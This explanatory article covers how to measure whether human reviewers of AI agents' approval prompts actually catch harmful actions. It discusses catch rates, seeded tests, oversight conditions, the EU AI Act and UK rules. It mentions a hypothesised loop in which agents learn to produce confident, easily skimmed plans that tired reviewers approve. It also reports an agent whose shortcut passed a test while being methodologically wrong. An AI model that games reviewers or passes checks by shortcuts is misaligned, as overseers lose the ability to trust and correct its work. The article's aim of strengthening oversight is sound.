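The approval rate, or its complement, the override rate, measures how often a gate changes what the agent does. A company can use it to estimate how much the gate interrupts work. It indicates little about how well reviewers detect harmful actions, as the two teams show.

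Time per decision can show that a review didn't happen, since nobody can read a 200-line script in two seconds, but a longer time doesn't prove that one did. In Yan's experiment, one group spent longer on each prompt than another but blocked no more overreach.

Confidence helps predict whether people will keep using a tool or go back to check its work, but it can be a misleading measure of detection. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who left a silent defect in the code were usually confident that the code met every requirement.

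Changes in these figures may be more informative than their level. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose that organisations monitor reviewers for signs of fading attention. These include review time falling while the approval rate stays the same, review time failing to rise as the agent's work becomes more complex, and reviewers disagreeing with the agent less and less. Because a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing, they also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

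Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. People get faster as they learn the commands, and they disagree with the agent less if it improves. Mitchell and colleagues propose the signs but didn't test whether they predict missed harms. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that an employer could reuse it to judge performance, and that people may change their behavior to score better. For example, a reviewer who knows that review time is measured can leave the prompt open while reading email.

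Approval rates could become even less reliable if developers use them to train agents. Mitchell and colleagues hypothesise a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed plans, training rewards those plans, and later agents produce more of them. The approval rate would then rise as reviewers' judgement got worse. They present no measurements of this loop.

### Counting harms caught and harms prevented

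The catch rate and false-block rate together distinguish the two teams. But they only cover harms that somebody has identified, so a high catch rate for deletions doesn't show that reviewers would notice a leaked access token.

Comparing total harm with and without a gate measures all of the gate's effects, including better planning and deterrence. This is the right comparison for a company deciding whether a gate is worth having. But it doesn't isolate detection, since better planning alone can greatly reduce harm.

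The comparison also takes a lot of effort. It requires similar tasks to be done without the gate, preferably in a sandbox, since the ungated agents will do some harm. The tasks that get a gate should preferably be chosen at random. If 1 action in 10,000 causes harm without the gate and the gate halves this, an experimenter would need about 470,000 actions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The experimenter would also have to find every harmful action in both groups.

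### Why ordinary records are rarely enough

If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a million reviews contain about 100 harmful actions. Reviewers who catch 14% of harmful actions would block 14 of them and approve 86. If they approve 97% of all requests, the 14 are among 30,000 refusals and the 86 are among 970,000 approvals. An auditor who re-examined 10,000 randomly chosen approvals would expect to find about one of the 86, and would have a 41% chance of finding none.

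Even if someone identified all 100, the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points in either direction. Individual reviewers are harder still to assess, because a programmer who answers 100 prompts a day would see a harmful one about once in 100 working days.

### Planting known harms

Airport security has the same problem, because hardly any bags contain a bomb. Threat image projection addresses this by inserting a picture of a weapon or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software tells the screener that the threat was a test image if they flag the bag, and records a miss if they let it through. The airport can therefore measure detection during ordinary work without putting anything dangerous in a bag.

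A seeded test of an approval prompt works the same way, as in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

The number of seeded items needed depends on the precision required. For a catch rate H and a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × H × (1 − H) / m²

With H at 0.14 and m at 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.14 × 0.86 / 0.0025, or about 185 items. The result would place the true rate between roughly 9% and 19%.

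That is enough for a rough estimate, but often not for comparing two designs. With 185 items per prompt design, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so an improvement from 14% to 20% could easily be due to chance.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. They won't be if a few reviewers see many of them, because a careless reviewer tends to miss several. If each reviewer sees five items and the correlation between one reviewer's results is 0.3, the sample has to be 2.2 times as large, or about 407 items. Reusing the same few commands causes a similar problem, since one difficult command can account for many misses.

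The false-block rate must be measured on a separate sample. Measuring a rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 requests known to be harmless. Most of these can be ordinary requests if harmful ones are very rare, because an occasional undetected harmful request will barely change the result.

### How a seeded test can mislead

Reviewers may learn to recognise the harmful commands planted to test them. A planted command might mention a folder that doesn't exist in the project, or come from a small collection that everyone has already seen. The measured catch rate would then rise without any improvement in detecting real harms. One safeguard is to also plant harmless commands in the same style. If reviewers block those too, they are probably spotting the tests.

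Reviewers may also behave differently because they know that tests occur, which can be useful. Becker's inserted targets helped people find the ordinary ones, and a company that seeds permanently benefits from the extra care as well as the measurement. If it stops after a month, though, it can't assume that the catch rate it measured will last.

Seeding also makes harmful items more common, which by itself can inflate the measured catch rate. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 and treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a false block. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, this reviewer catches only about 1% of harmful actions when using the best threshold. Adding 100 seeded items to 10,000 requests raises prevalence to about 1%, and the reviewer then catches 78% at the new best threshold. A reviewer who moved only half as far from neutral as the theory recommends would still go from catching 22%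 without the seeds to 78% with them.

Keeping the seeds rare reduces this distortion but lengthens the test. At one seed per 1,000 prompts, still ten times the natural rate in this example, 185 seeds require 185,000 prompts. Fifty programmers who each answer 100 prompts a day would finish in 37 working days, while one programmer would need 1,850. A company can therefore measure a team's catch rate this way much more easily than an individual's.

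Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They describe a miss as direct evidence of degraded judgement, which is too strong a claim for a single item. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of harms will miss about one canary in five even when their judgement has not declined. Showing a decline requires comparing the reviewer's results on many items with their earlier results, and the figures above give a rough idea of how long that would take.

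Overreach is the hardest harm to plant in a test because it depends on what the user wanted at the time. If a test contains only obviously destructive commands, reviewers will catch a higher share of them than they would of overreach.

### What an effective reviewer needs

A low catch rate shows that reviewers miss harms without showing why. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to look for the cause. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold:

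- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would avert it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone severely short of sleep may fail this condition, and so may someone whose job is so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
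- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. It follows that a programmer whose prompt shows only "python3 setup.py" isn't responsible for failing to stop what the script does, because the prompt didn't include the necessary information.

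The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager whose duties to choose the best candidates and to prevent unfairness may conflict. Programmers who review their own agents have a similar conflict, since every refusal delays work they want finished. Accountability can make this worse if it applies to only one kind of decision, because someone who has to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output pass.

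These conditions can't replace a test. Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness is a matter of degree and leave open how much a given situation requires. "Enough" knowledge means enough to achieve the aim, so the surest way to check for it is often to see whether reviewers catch the harm. The conditions are more useful for interpreting the result. For example, if reviewers catch more harmful actions when prompts name each branch's owner, they had lacked knowledge, but if misses cluster late in the day, lapses in attention are a likelier cause.

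Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, give a partly similar list, based on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents perform ordinary research tasks. Their four components are knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. They argue that intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

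| Sterz and colleagues | Closest components in Passi and Singh | Example in the branch deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Control and intervention | Refusing stops the deletion, and the agent can't do it another way |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge and observation | The prompt shows whose branches the command would delete |
| Self-control | None | The programmer still reads properly at the 60th prompt |
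| Fitting intentions | None | The programmer cares about colleagues' work as well as finishing |

Passi and Singh ask the organisations that use agents to give reviewers time, training and authority, which would support self-control and good intentions. But their components mostly describe what the system must provide, while half of Sterz's conditions concern the reviewer. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed put most effort into intervention, and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what an agent has done.

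One of their cases also shows how a measurement can go wrong before any reviewer is involved. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed the test. The lead researcher discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

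A company that labels agent actions by their results would make the same mistake. It would count the shortcut as harmless and a reviewer's objection to it as a false block, which would make its catch rates unreliable.

Passi and Singh studied one laboratory closely and didn't measure catch rates. Passi also co-wrote the proposal to monitor reviewers and the interview study with 17 developers, so these three works don't independently confirm one another.

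### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act and data protection law do not require anyone to measure a catch rate, and neither do the UK's rules on automated decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest by requiring that people can oversee certain systems "effectively".

The article covers high-risk systems. These include systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A coding agent that tidies up branches probably isn't high-risk, so most of the approval prompts programmers see would fall outside the article.

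According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider, which develops the system, must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand and monitor the system, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to follow it, and stop the system safely.

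Sterz and colleagues match most of this list to their own conditions. Rejecting an output and stopping the system require causal power and self-control, and understanding and interpreting it require epistemic access. Their condition of fitting intentions has almost no equivalent in the list, since the law regulates what people do more than what they want. They also note that the list covers the system's output but not its input, though a reviewer may need to understand both.

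The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The hospital policy also required nurses to verify separately, and the experience there suggests that regulators should check whether the second person actually works independently.

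These requirements do not apply yet. The rules for the listed areas of use were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply to AI systems used in those areas from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

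### Why awareness is hard to prove

The clause on automation bias has attracted particular criticism. Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that, to their knowledge, it is the first EU legal rule to name a cognitive bias. It requires that reviewers can "remain aware" of the bias, but awareness is a state of mind, so a court would have to infer it from indirect evidence.

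One possibility is to show that automation bias occurred, but a single wrong decision rarely proves this, because a person can agree with a faulty system for many reasons. Repeating the decisions under experimental conditions would give better evidence, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to cost too much in most cases. They think courts will rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had learned about the bias and check time stamps for suspiciously fast decisions. A slow decision would prove little about whether the reviewer was biased.

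Courts may also not know what the right decision was, in which case they can't tell whether a reviewer who approved the output missed an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But the difference is only one person, and a reviewer might reasonably judge the process fair. EU discrimination law doesn't simply adopt the provider's threshold either.

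Another problem is that the clause places the duty only on providers, who control the interface and the instructions. The organisation using the system controls workload and staffing, which also affect automation bias. A separate article requires that organisation to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that each party should be responsible for the causes it controls.

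Even if a provider proved that every reviewer understood automation bias, it would not have shown that any of them would catch an error, which matters more. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the article as requiring measures that work, not just a notice. They suggest the "gold standard" might be to test a particular oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they doubt legislators will demand this for every high-risk system. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to accompany the Act, and Laux and Ruschemeier want these to refer to current research on automation bias. Such a standard could specify seeded tests for the riskiest uses without changing Article 14.

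They also object to an exemption in the Act that lets a provider decide for itself that a system in one of the listed areas isn't high-risk, for example because the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A provider can therefore exempt a system from the oversight rules by promising human review, even if the reviewer would simply follow the system.

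### Meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article does not apply if a human reviewer really makes the decision.

In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked beyond the reviewer's formal role and considered whether the final decision on a loan depended decisively on an automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank that follows the score 97% of the time might be doing so, but the percentage alone wouldn't prove it, because staff could have assessed each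 case and agreed with the score.

In the UK, new provisions replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics.

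The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains its test in *Meaningful human involvement*. The reviewer must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the system doesn't count, because that happens before anyone decides about a particular person.

This fits earlier UK and EU guidance. In 2019 the ICO summarised its own advice and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. According to that summary, reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, have the power to go against it, and not apply it routinely.

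The ICO has also examined how employers meet the test. Most employers using automated recruitment tools believed that their managers made the decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools often did. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject the candidates.

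Such an employer isn't necessarily breaking the law. It can either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the required safeguards, which include letting people challenge the result. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance the ICO issued for consultation on 31 March, is meant to help organisations tell which kind of decision they are making. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

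The recruitment case shows how the legal test differs from a catch rate. The ICO looked at whether managers considered each application and were able to change the outcome. An employer could also measure the catch rate by planting invented applications from strong candidates, giving them red scores and counting how often managers overrode the score. A manager who read every red application in full would probably satisfy the ICO but might still reject all the strong ones because of the score.
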